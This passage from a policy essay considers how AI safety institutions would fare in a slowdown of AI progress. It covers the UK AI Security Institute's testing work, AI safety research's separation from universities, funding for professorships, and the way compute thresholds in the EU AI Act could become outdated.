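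In a downturn without a plateau, new models would still bring new dangers, so testing them before release would matter as much as it does now. But officials might cut these tests if they mistook falling share prices for a sign that the technology was failing. The UK institute would be especially exposed because it is best known for such tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it also help build a private industry of AI testing firms and study ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. Both would give the institute work when few new models appear, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

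### The distance from universities

Universities could keep research going through a stall, as they did for neural networks, but AI safety has developed largely outside them. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, describes a field with its own training programmes, donors and places to publish. Researchers often post results on the forum LessWrong instead of submitting them to a journal. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

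The article's main complaint is that ideas get too little outside criticism. Specialists in language processing say that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore earlier research and rediscover its methods. Other researchers compare studies of scheming AI with 1970s experiments in teaching apes language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior.

These habits would do more harm in a stall. A researcher whose charity closes may need a university job, and a hiring committee will look for published papers and references from people it knows. Someone with five years of forum posts could lose to a weaker candidate with a conventional record. Students who arrived ten years later would have to work out which of thousands of posts were reliable, with few reviews to guide them. Officials already made doubtful by missed forecasts would also have less reason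 to trust the findings.

The defence is that universities were too slow and often uninterested. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Universities can't afford to train leading models, and federal agencies have funded little alignment research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review is also in poor shape, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT and most machine-learning researchers now share papers before anyone has reviewed them.

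This defence is convincing while AI improves as fast as it did in 2026. At that pace, research that reached companies three months late could be too late for the model it was about. But the defence weakens as progress slows, because a three-month delay would then matter very little. Universities would also find it easier to take part after a plateau, once open-weight models had caught up with the leading ones.

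Academic jobs take years to create, so it would be a mistake to wait for a stall before funding them. If endowing a professorship costs $5 million, then $100 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026, would pay for 20 permanent posts. If each professor trained one new researcher a year, they would produce 200 in a decade. Journals are even cheaper. Volunteers have run the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* since 2000, more than a decade before neural networks became popular again.

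Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Naomi Saphra, who studies AI models at Harvard, says academia has no shortage of students who want to work on safety. In a stall, however, many of those students might choose another subject. Professors can change subject too, so a permanent post secures a researcher's job more reliably than it secures work on safety.

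### Rules for AI that no longer exists

An institution that lasts for decades may end up enforcing rules written for older technology. In 1999, Apple's new desktop computer was fast enough to fall under American export controls on supercomputers, and the government raised the limit a few months later. Improvements in ordinary computers had made that rule too strict, but changes in technology could also make a rule about AI too weak.

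The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a dangerous model needs four times that much in 2027, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year, then by 2030 a company could train an equally dangerous model with half the threshold amount. A new paradigm could make the threshold obsolete more suddenly. For example, if a system kept learning after its release, its training might have no clear end.

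Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. But in a long stall, officials would have little reason to use these provisions to revisit rules that seemed to work.

Businesses could add to the inertia. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain's AI testing industry already accounts for 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. They want the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for testing firms, and the national accreditation service to certify those firms. They also hope the institute's testing software, Inspect, becomes the industry standard. Firms that earned money this way would probably defend the institute's budget in a downturn. They would also have reason to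 defend the tests they already sell, even after those tests stopped finding the main dangers.

The MPs' report says regulation must become more flexible to keep up with AI. But the loose mandate that would let the UK institute switch to a new kind of AI also let a minister change its purpose with a speech. A law could reduce this problem by requiring an institute to test the most capable AI systems in use and publish the results, while letting its scientists decide how to measure capability and which tests to run. The institute would need some staff who worked on approaches other than language models, or it might not recognise the next kind of AI until companies were already selling it.
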